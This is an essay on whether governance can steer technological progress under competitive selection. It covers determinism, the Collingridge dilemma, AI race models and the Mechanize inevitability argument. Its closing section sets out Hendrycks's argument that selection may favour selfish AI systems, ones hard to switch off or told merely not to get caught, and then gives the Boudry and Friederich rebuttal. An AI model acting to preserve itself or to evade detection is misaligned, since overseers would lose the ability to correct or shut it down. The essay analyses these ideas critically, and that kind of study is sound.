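# Can governance steer technological progress when competition selects what gets built?

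## What it would mean to steer technology

Technology governance is the effort of governments, international bodies, companies and professions to influence which technologies people build and how they use them. Writers disagree about how much this effort can achieve. Some hold that competition between firms and between states determines which technologies win, so a law or treaty can delay a technology but cannot change where development ends up. Others hold that prices, institutions and accidents set the direction, and that people can change much of this.

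AI has revived an old argument about whether governance can steer technology. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over history, and only secondarily disputes about material facts. If so, the terms need to be defined before the evidence can help. Steering a technology means deliberately changing its timing, order, form, use or existence, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

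### Selection without biology

The claim that competition decides what gets built relies on a comparison with natural selection, and the comparison is closer than it sounds. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. While all three hold, the population will change.

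These conditions do not require genes, and Lewontin says that the inheritance could be cultural. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. A trait's selection pressure is the difference it makes to growth or survival in a given environment.

Car models differ in size, price and engine. Designers base each new model largely on existing ones, which is a kind of inheritance. Some models sell for decades, while manufacturers drop others after a year or two. Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, applied statistics that palaeontologists use on fossils to 3,575 car and truck models that 172 manufacturers produced in the United States between 1896 and 2014. They counted a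 model's first year of production as its birth and its last as its extinction. The number of models already on the market explained the births and extinctions far better than oil prices or economic growth did.

That is decent evidence that crowding matters, but weaker evidence for selection in the full sense. The researchers recorded no traits, so they could not tell which features helped a model survive or whether its successors inherited them. Lewontin similarly worried that his fellow biologists readily saw selection at work on molecules, populations and whole species with almost no direct verification.

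Technological change differs from biological evolution mainly in that inventors plan. Möller, Speck and colleagues (2025), in *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, point out that engineers define a device's purpose at the start and optimise towards it, whereas biological evolution works by trial and error. Inventors also copy from one another. A carmaker can adopt a laptop's battery in a way that a squirrel cannot adopt a bat's wing. Because designs borrow across lineages, *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015) recommends drawing the ancestry of technologies as a network instead of a tree. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* gives planning and copying as the reasons to expect culture to change faster than bodies do. But Wagner and Rosen (2014), in *Spaces of the possible*, count trial and error and the sideways transfer of information among the things that biological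 and technological innovation have in common.

Planning changes where new variants come from, but selection still sorts them afterwards. Engineers may intend a car to sell, and buyers may still reject it. Planning does give governance an opening that has no equivalent in nature, since a designer can read a new law and redesign the car before any customer has chosen. Lewontin's conditions also don't require the environment to stay fixed. If a government raises the tax on petrol, a different car does well. Selection alone therefore implies no particular destination. To argue for one, a writer has to add that nobody can change the environment for long, because whoever tries will lose to whoever doesn't. Most of the real disagreement is about this added claim.

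### Determinism, strong and weak

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In the strong version, technology can follow only one path, and human choices affect at most how fast a society moves along it. In the weak version, the available knowledge and materials rule out many technologies at any given time, but which of the remaining ones people build depends partly on what their society rewards.

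The economist Heilbroner (1967) made the classic early argument, in *Do Machines Make History?*, that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technology has “one and only one grand avenue of advance”. He offered three pieces of evidence: inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time; technology makes no great leaps (nobody in 1700 was trying to get power out of the atom, for example); and scientists can predict in general terms what machines will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years.

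He saw two constraints underlying these. First, people cannot build what nobody understands. Second, they need the industrial capacity to build what they do understand. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and the steam power industry had to wait for metalworking and machine tools to catch up. Many industries have to change together before a new technology can spread, and that takes capital, which accumulates slowly.

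The constraints are the stronger half of the case, but they don't show that technology must follow a single avenue. If a technology needs both A and B, both must come before it, but that doesn't mean A must come before B. Prerequisites rule out some sequences and leave many others open. The three pieces of evidence are weaker still, as Heilbroner admitted when he warned that it is easy to look back at any sequence of events and mistake it for a necessary one.

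He also conceded that the direction of advance depends partly on the rewards a society offers, and so on social policy. He recommended viewing the influence of machines on social relations as a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James. He ended by treating determinism as the problem of a particular period, when technical change is uncontrolled and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. On that reading, determinism describes societies with weak controls and would become less true if the controls got stronger.

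Historians have mostly gone further in this direction. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) collects thirteen essays on the question, including Heilbroner's. According to the book's description, historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally conclude that technologies are social products, open to democratic control. This conclusion may depend partly on the scale of study, since choices and accidents may be easier to see up close and an overall path easier to see across a thousand years.

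### What governance might change

The rate of technological progress is how fast capabilities grow overall, and its direction is which capabilities grow. A government that doubles every research budget may change the rate, while one that moves half of a fixed budget from jet engines to batteries changes the direction. People often confuse the two, which matters because evidence that nobody can stop technical progress is about its rate and doesn't show whether anyone can change its direction.

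Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, criticise European Union policy for treating innovation as good in general, whatever kind it is. Officials count the jobs a programme creates but don't compare them with the jobs the same money would have created if spent another way.

Within direction and rate together there are five things that governance might change:

1. When a technology arrives. French and then English manufacturers tried interchangeable parts, and the system took root in neither country. According to Heilbroner, it succeeded in America largely because the government supported it.
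2. The order in which technologies arrive. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to an essay by the company Mechanize which calls the future of AI already written, offers renewable energy as a technology that people deliberately pushed ahead. The name for doing this on purpose is differential technological development.
3. The form a technology takes. American carmakers re-engineered their cars to meet fuel-efficiency standards.
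4. How people use it. A speed limit leaves the car exactly as it was and changes what drivers do with it.
5. Whether anyone develops it at all. Many countries forbid the cloning of human beings, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child.

These five overlap. Delaying one technology but not its rivals changes the order in which they arrive, and people living through a long enough delay can't tell it apart from the technology never existing. The distinctions still matter because a determinist can concede some of the five and deny the others. Heilbroner's argument about prerequisites bears on order but gives almost no reason to doubt that technology can be slowed. Proving that governments can change how people use a technology doesn't refute the claim that its arrival was inevitable.

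### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if governance can in principle change all five, it still has to act at the right moment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that this moment is hard to find. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes his best-known line: “When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen”. He added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

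*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but its effects show up only once people have deployed it, scaled it up and arranged their lives around it. A city council in 1905 could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but it didn't know what harm they would do. By 1965 it knew about smog and road deaths, but restricting cars was much harder because a large share of its voters drove to work.

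Collingridge called the second situation entrenchment and thought that competition made it worse. According to Genus and Stirling, he meant rivalry between states as well as firms. Once all the rivals assume that the same technology is the future, they compete to improve it and stop looking for alternatives. He also described a "hedging circle", with energy supply as the example. Planners build extra capacity in case demand grows. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The growth then appears to confirm the forecast, so the planners build more.

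He still thought control was possible. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to fix, meaning those with small units, short lead times and low fixed costs, and keeping several options alive at once. His examples of technologies that lack these traits included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. But small, flexible systems give up economies of scale. A firm or state in a close race may feel unable to do that, so his advice is hardest to follow where competition is strongest.

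The dilemma usually holds, but not always. People can foresee some harms, and they sometimes miss others because of who does the research. Genus and Stirling mention Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Better and more independent research might have revealed the danger years earlier, when change was still easy.

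### The problem of the counterfactual

Every claim about whether governance steered a technology depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a government bans a technology and it never appears, the ban may have worked, or there may have been little demand for it. If the technology appears ten years later, the ban may have failed, or it may have delayed the technology by nine years.

The car data show how easily regulation can be credited with a change that may have had other causes. Gjesfjeld and colleagues found that the rate at which new models appeared shifted around 1984, and they note that this coincides with the re-engineering of cars for fuel efficiency. Fuel-efficiency standards may have caused the shift, but so may oil prices, which had jumped twice since 1973, or Japanese manufacturers, who were taking customers from Detroit. The researchers tested oil prices and economic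 growth as explanations over the whole period, but not regulation.

Researchers cannot rerun the twentieth century, so they use substitutes such as comparing countries. Heilbroner, for example, repeats the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's observation that Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, which counts against engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into office work. But countries differ in many ways at once. America supported interchangeable parts and also had high wages and no guild traditions, so comparing it with France and England cannot separate the effects of these factors.

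A more rigorous method compares inventors or firms affected by a new tax, subsidy or rule with similar ones that were not. These comparisons provide the best available evidence of cause and effect, but they mostly cover a few years and modest changes. A measured shift in what inventors patent does not by itself show that the policy changed the long-term course of technology.

Independent invention can help test the strong determinist's claim that technology follows a single path. If societies with no contact develop the same things in the same order, policy probably had little influence on that order. Heilbroner suggested that science had followed roughly parallel sequences in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. But Arab scholars read Greek works and Europeans read Arab ones, so the four sequences were not all independent.

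Researchers can use formal models to explore counterfactuals, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Gjesfjeld and colleagues started with the 28 hybrid and electric car models in production in 2014 and projected them forward twice, once at constant rates of birth and extinction and once with the crowding effect they had measured in American cars generally. The projections diverge, and without crowding, variety can appear to grow without limit. But constant rates fitted the short record of hybrid and electric cars slightly better, so the researchers were assuming that the crowding effect would carry over from American cars generally.

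Finally, archived budgets, minutes and private letters can show that a government wanted a technology, had the means to build it, and stopped for a stated reason. These records may be the only direct evidence of whether governance ever prevents a technology altogether. But the officials who wrote them had reasons to slant them. They like to record a principled decision when the real reason was a lack of money, and a state that continued the work in secret will have been careful about what it filed.

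## The argument that competition decides what gets built

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an unusually blunt case for technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written*, published in October. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They argue that somebody will build AI that replaces human workers outright, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

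They don't lay the argument out formally, but it has five premises:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and nobody designed this tree of dependencies.
2. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, somebody soon builds it. Often several people do so independently.
3. A problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face the same problem end up with much the same technology.
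4. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, efforts to prevent its development fail.
5. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them does not.

Therefore full automation will come, whatever anyone decides. (They also think it would be a good thing, which is a separate claim.)

The argument depends most on premise 4, which says that governments cannot prevent technologies that offer large advantages. Without it, the fact that many people could build something does not imply that somebody will. A society could discover everything in the order that premises 1 to 3 suggest and still decline to build something it knew how to build. Premise 5 is a forecast about AI, and it would prove little if governments could prevent such technologies.

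The essay supports this claim with four cases. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored the printing press, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

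In all four cases, the technology already existed when the authorities tried to restrict it. The cases are therefore evidence that inventions are hard to contain, but not that they are hard to prevent. Barnett and his co-authors also chose the four cases as examples of failure, so we can infer little from them about how often such efforts succeed.

The essay discusses two apparent counterexamples. It argues that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. It accepts human cloning as a genuine exception, but one whose competitive benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. These exceptions make the claim a good deal narrower. The essay begins by asserting that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever it chooses. By premise 4, it allows that governments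 may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, though it still denies that anyone can keep a sufficiently advantageous technology from existing. Its only support for the claims about order and form is the dependency tree and the idea of a single efficient solution.

The concession may matter more than its authors think, because someone who accepts the Mechanize conclusion could still care a great deal about how and when the outcome arrives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that a lot of water is nowhere near the lowest point it could reach. Some sits in lakes and glaciers miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The reply also compares how British colonies became independent. Britain was going to lose all of them eventually, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while in India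 the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

### Why rivals end up with the same technology

Barnett and his co-authors say little about why prevention fails, except that a nation without AI would quickly fall far behind. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe had proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Groups such as states compete for wealth and military power. A group whose technology makes it richer or stronger can expand, conquer its neighbours or attract imitators. A group that passes up the advantage must copy its rivals or else shrink or lose its independence. After enough time the surviving groups look alike, and technology appears to have followed a logic of its own, even if nobody wanted the result.

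Dafoe treats this argument as a special case of a wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which many things besides war and trade can influence which technologies spread. The wider theory is compatible with the work of historians who find that technologies are social products, because people's tastes, laws and beliefs can determine which technologies spread where military and economic pressure is weak.

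The most important condition on the theory is the scale of analysis. The theory can predict broad types of technology across many societies and long periods, but it predicts little about the details of a design, one country or the next few years. For example, a lobbyist or the minister's old friends may determine which of two fighter planes an air ministry orders in a given year. Such influences matter much less to whether the major powers have air forces at all fifty years later, because a power without one would be vulnerable to the others. Most laws operate at the smaller scale, where the theory is weakest. A determinist can answer that the effects of laws disappear in the long run, but then has to specify how long that takes.

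The argument also requires competition to be intense, and its intensity varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that the structure of world politics affects how hard states compete, and therefore how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of new technology, which they adopt partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. If they are right, politics partly creates the pressure to adopt, and diplomacy that makes states feel safer would weaken that pressure.

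Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, describes a danger he calls "value erosion from competition", in which rivalry tends to wear away anything people value that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Safety is the usual example, but he adds privacy, equality and sustainability. He thinks global institutions could in principle control this, though rivalry between great powers, unequal interests and fast-changing technology make it hard. Without such control, he expects competition to pull the future towards whatever is most adaptive.

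*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, is the classic version of the idea for firms. Nelson and Winter thought that firms mostly run on routines, which are settled ways of setting prices, organising production or deciding how much to spend on research. Economists had usually assumed that a firm surveys its options and picks the most profitable. In Nelson and Winter's account, a firm keeps its routines while they work tolerably well and looks for new ones when profits are disappointing. Profitable firms invest and grow, so their routines come to cover more of the industry, even if no manager knows which routine made the firm profitable. This fits Lewontin's three conditions quite well, since routines differ, persist from year to year and affect growth.

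Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, likewise compares routines to genes, but stresses that they operate within rules people have designed. He also argues that selection works on several levels. Competition within a group may favour selfish behaviour while competition between groups favours cooperation, and institutions affect which kind of competition is stronger. He expresses this with the Price equation, which splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into one part due to differences between groups and another due to differences within them.

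The two parts can have opposite effects, as in this invented example. Country A has 80 units of output from careful firms and 20 from fast ones, and country B has the reverse. Fast firms grow slightly faster than careful firms in the same country, but their accidents hurt everyone there. In A, careful output grows by a factor of 1.30 in a year and fast output by 1.40. In B, where accidents are common, the factors are 1.00 and 1.10. The careful firms' share of output falls in both countries, from 80% to 79% in A and from 20% to about 19% in B. Yet their share of the two countries' combined output rises from 50% to 52%, because A grows much more than B. The effect lasts only while the countries stay different, which in A probably requires a rule that stops fast firms from taking over.

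### Growth rates, penalties and leakage

Competition can take decades to push caution out. Suppose careful firms grow by 20% a year and fast firms by 30%, and fast firms start with 10% of the market. The ratio of fast to careful output starts at 1 to 9 and grows by about 8.3% a year (1.30/1.20 ≈ 1.083). Fast firms then have about 20% of the market after ten years, 36% after twenty, and half after about 27.

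The careful firms never fail in this example. By year 27 they are more than 130 times as large as when they started, but they have lost their majority. The result is very sensitive to the difference in growth rates. If fast firms grew by a factor of 1.21 a year instead of 1.30, they would need about 265 years to gain a majority, and no market keeps the same products, firms and laws for that long.

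If a regulator catches each fast firm with probability *q* in any year, and the penalty takes a share *L* of a caught firm's growth factor, fast firms as a group grow by a factor of 1.30 × (1 − *qL*). That falls below 1.20 once *qL* exceeds about 0.077, and competition then favours the careful firms. A regulator that catches half of the fast firms each year needs a penalty of a little over 15%, which cuts a caught firm's growth factor from 1.30 to 1.10. One that catches a tenth of them needs a penalty of 77%, which leaves a caught firm at less than a third of its size the year before. Few governments would do that to a large employer, so better detection is usually more realistic.

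The penalty could also come from the press. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates self-interested developers and users, with press coverage that damages the reputation of developers who cut corners. Coverage could push developers towards safe products, but not if the reporting was unreliable or safety cost too much. In the growth example, unreliable reporting corresponds to a low *q*, and costly safety to a wide gap between the two growth figures, 1.20 and 1.30. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of repeated dealings between users and developers, unsafe strategies can likewise persist or even dominate where enforcement is weak.

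The harder problem for a regulator is leakage, the movement of restricted activity to places or actors the restriction does not reach. Suppose a rule works perfectly on 70% of the market, where every firm grows 20% a year, while the 30% outside the rule grows 30% a year. The firms outside the rule will hold more than half the market in about 11 years, even if no firm breaks the law or moves abroad. If firms do move, it will happen sooner.

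This is probably the best argument for premise 4, and it explains the failure of the British machinery ban and of American encryption policy better than any general law of progress does. But governments can sometimes change the conditions it assumes. The example assumes that outsiders can sell anywhere. If the regulated countries refuse products made outside the rule, the outsiders lose access to most of their customers and may no longer grow by a factor of 1.30. The example also assumes that caution always slows growth, whereas buyers may prefer a supplier they trust. A rule can also delay the outsiders without covering the whole market. If only 1% of the market were outside the rule, they would need about 57 years to pass half the market.

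### Racing for a single prize

Market shares shift gradually, so a firm that falls behind has time to respond. A race for one large prize is harsher. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

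In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The loss is the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because capability then matters more than cutting corners.

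If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. To overtake a leader with lead Δ and safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to set its own safety level at least Δ lower. That is worth doing if *s* − Δ, its payoff from winning, is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping *s* no higher than Δ/*e*, so the narrower its lead, the more risk it must take to stay in front.

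In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the larger risks. For µ = 2 the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, sharing information can increase the danger. Laboratories that publish their progress may build trust, but they also show the runner-up how close it is. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, however, public information can be safer than private information. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. With private information, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win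 against four others than against one.

The model assumes that somebody builds the AI, since no team can drop out and no government can stop the race. It therefore cannot support the claim that AI is inevitable. It does show that the safety of the result depends on things people can influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and directing research towards approaches where cutting corners brings little advantage. The last suggestion is steering in the full sense, because it changes the form of the technology.

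### When regulation helps and when it costs too much

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race with many rounds to ask when a regulator should step in. Developers need *W* rounds of work to win a prize *B*, and earn a smaller income *b* in each round. A developer who acts safely pays a cost *c* each round and works at speed 1. One who cuts corners avoids this cost and works at a higher speed *s*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, with probability *p*<sub>r</sub> if it always cuts corners. Somebody may also discover the unsafe work in any round, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

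Developers in this model copy whoever is doing well, with occasional random changes, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The model therefore describes selection in the sense of the previous section, with imitation in place of inheritance.

Take one of the paper's own settings, with a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds and a speed of 1.5 for corner-cutters. Per-round income is small enough to ignore. Two safe developers share the prize and average 50 per round each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and average 75 before setbacks. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes everything, which comes to 150 per round before setbacks, and the safe one gets nothing. What happens next depends on the risk:

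- If the chance of a setback is 90%, the lone corner-cutter averages only 15. Safety pays, and developers learn to be safe without a regulator.
- If it is 60%, the lone corner-cutter averages 60, which beats 50, so corner-cutting spreads. Once everyone does it, everyone averages 30. This is the dilemma zone, where regulation helps.
- If it is 20%, two corner-cutters average 60 each and are better off than two safe developers. Forcing them to be safe costs more than it saves.

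The boundaries follow from the same payoffs. Safety is better for the group when 1 > (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s*, or *p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*. To find which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues add up what each strategy earns against a safe and an unsafe opponent. The safe strategy has the higher total when *p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, the dilemma zone therefore lies between *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.33 and *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.78.

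With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where developers act safely without intervention disappears, because it is more likely that at least one developer cuts corners and wins. Adding developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move does not shift the thresholds in a short race.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more, so careful strategies tend to win. The dilemma then reverses, because developers can be too cautious where the risk is low, and relaxing the monitoring makes them better off. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how long the race is and how dangerous the shortcuts are, but the Collingridge dilemma suggests that it won't learn either in time.

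The model makes deregulation look better than it should because it defines social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. In one version, setbacks spread to the other racers, but this doesn't change the thresholds in a short race. Accidents can also harm people who are not racing, and counting their losses would shrink the zone in which corner-cutting is best for everyone. The model's warning about over-regulation is therefore weak for a technology whose accidents mostly hurt bystanders.

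In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that works even if the regulator does not know the risk. Punishing every developer who cuts corners helps in the dilemma zone but suppresses useful speed where risks are low. Their rule lets developers pledge in pairs to act safely. If a developer pledges and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A developer who refuses to pledge faces no penalty.

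Many developers who pledge are safe only towards others who have pledged, and cut corners against everyone else. A developer who refuses to pledge therefore loses the large gains that came from racing against a careful rival. In the simulations, pledges produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone did, and they left low-risk races mostly unrestricted. But pledges require somebody who can detect cheating and slow the cheater down. A national regulator may be able to do that to a firm, but it is much harder for one great power to do it to another.

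Developers in these models also start out equally well connected, unlike real developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) modelled the race on networks in which some participants have far more connections and influence than others, and found that it was still possible to promote the desirable behaviour.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave this way by putting 338 participants into a two-player version of the race. A safe move advanced a player by one step, while an unsafe move advanced them by one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more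 careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and the opponent's last move was the clearest predictor of their choices. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models. The researchers ran these analyses after their planned tests gave null results, so the findings need to be replicated. If they hold up, they count against a policy that relies on telling developers how dangerous their shortcuts are. A developer that reacts mainly to its rival will respond better to a rule that visibly binds the rival too.

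### Where selection is weak

The growth example and both race models assume that a competitor who gives up an advantage will soon be worse off for it, but that isn't true in several common situations.

A firm with a secure monopoly can decline to build something profitable and still be in business ten years later, because no competitor can take its customers. This can help or hinder governance. A monopolist has room to be careful, and a regulator has only one firm to watch, but the monopolist can also ignore a better technology that would have benefited everyone else.

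Slack has a similar effect, because organisations with money to spare can act against their immediate interests. Drago points out that Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a non-profit with a billion dollars pledged by donors who did not expect a return. A simple model of competitive pressure would not predict either decision, and both had large effects on the technology.

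Whole communities can have slack too. *Water Above the Ocean* notes that the Amish still exist despite all the incentives of the modern world, whereas in a feudal age a stronger neighbour would have conquered a less efficient society. The Amish can refuse modern technology partly because they live in a country whose army uses it. Great powers have no such protector, so the example applies less well to them.

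Slow payoffs also weaken selection, as the 265-year case showed. If a technology brings a benefit only after several decades, nobody has reason to panic about a rival's head start, and governments have time to agree on a common rule. Barnett and his co-authors give this reason for setting cloning aside. It probably applies to much else, since many new technologies are expensive and not very good at first.

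Governments can most easily create the last situation deliberately, by making rules that cover all serious rivals. If every firm has to accept the same restriction, careful firms no longer lose ground by accepting it. In the growth example, a rule that holds all firms to 1.20 leaves market shares unchanged. Growth is then slower for everyone, which voters may or may not accept. It is difficult to get all the rivals to join and to check that they comply. This is ordinary regulation when the rivals are firms in one country, but rival states need a treaty that they can verify, and all the obstacles Dafoe lists apply.

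Some rivalries may not be races. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that existing models mostly assume the winner takes everything, while several advanced AI products may be able to coexist. The review also mentions arrangements that make losing less harmful, such as shared safety testing between laboratories and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits widely. In terms of Armstrong's model, such a clause lowers enmity, because a rival's success is less bad for a team that gets part of the profits.

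### Drago's reply and the problem of testing

Luke Drago, whose company builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people, calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. His objection is partly moral, because treating the outcome as fixed excuses the people who speed it up.

His positive case is that people have steered technology before, by developing one thing ahead of another. Besides renewable energy, he cites the Apollo programme, which put resources into a goal that the market would not have reached for decades. Apollo is an odd example for his side, since the United States went to the moon because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Still, it shows that rivals can sometimes choose what they compete at, because neither military nor economic survival required a moon landing.

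Drago sees two ways to steer AI. The first is through researchers' choice of employer, which matters because very few people can advance the most capable systems. He cites one researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. This choice will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research. The second is through what he calls a countermarket, the demand that a harmful technology creates for its own remedy. For example, people who fear that AI will replace them may pay for AI that keeps them employable. Whether such products could keep up with full automation depends on prices and incentives, and he admits that he can't guarantee they would.

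He also thinks the company's behaviour contradicts its theory, because the essay on inevitability ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and he sees no reason to recruit people to bring about something that will happen anyway. But Barnett and his co-authors say that people can hasten full automation, and they want to hasten it. The advertisement is consistent with that, although it confirms that they think people can influence the timing.

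Drago's most serious objection is that no evidence could count against the theory. If governments successfully restrict a technology, a determinist can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. If nobody has built it, the determinist can say that the advantage must be slow to arrive, and if it appears after a long delay, that the obstacles only slowed it down. Because the theory can explain any of these outcomes after the fact, it doesn't predict any of them. Lewontin and his fellow biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar complaint about their own field in 1979: when one adaptive explanation for a trait failed, their colleagues tended to supply another.

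The objection succeeds against the essay as written, because the essay doesn't specify how large or how quick an advantage has to be. It doesn't refute the underlying theory, which can be tested if someone measures the advantage separately from the outcome. In the growth example, an economist could estimate the figures 1.20 and 1.30 in the first few years and use them to predict market shares in year 20. For states, the equivalent is what generals and ministers expected from a technology before they decided whether to pursue it. If they expected a quick and overwhelming advantage, could have built the technology, had no close substitute and still held back for decades, premise 4 is false. Cloning can't provide that test if its benefits would come as slowly as Barnett and his co-authors expect. Weapons are a better test because their advantage is often immediate and governments write down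 what they expect from them.

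## Whether AI systems are under natural selection or human breeding

The competitors discussed so far are firms and states. But AI systems may also be under selection, because developers copy some, build new ones from them and drop others. If that selection favours traits no developer wants, rules that bind developers may not be enough to steer the technology.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case for this in 2023. His argument runs roughly as follows:

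1. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, and they will go on differing because users want different things from them.
2. New systems resemble old ones. Developers modify earlier models, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before.
3. Some systems spread further than others, because people copy, imitate and keep the ones that serve them best.
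4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems, and competition between companies and between armies may make it strong enough to overpower safety measures.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, which spreads an organism's own information at the expense of others.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, though they need not be malicious or even aware. Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one that it can switch off at any time and one that its daily operations depend on so heavily that switching it off would halt the business. The second will probably last longer, even if nobody designed it to. Similarly, a system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it may earn less and be copied less often.

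Hendrycks also doubts that the usual ways cooperation evolves would protect people. Animals help their relatives, but humans and AI systems are not related. Animals also return favours, but humans may eventually have little to offer a far more capable system.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions and are hard to dispute. Whether the fourth holds depends on how intense the competition is and what rules competitors face, as in the race models. The fifth has drawn the most criticism.

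### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's fifth premise holds for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants succeed. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that the difference strongly affects which traits evolve, even though it doesn't affect whether evolution happens.

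Their test is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if humans decide which of them breed, and feral if they escape and breed on their own. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. By this test AI systems are still domesticated, because they are under breeder control, meaning that humans decide which systems to copy and keep. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete.

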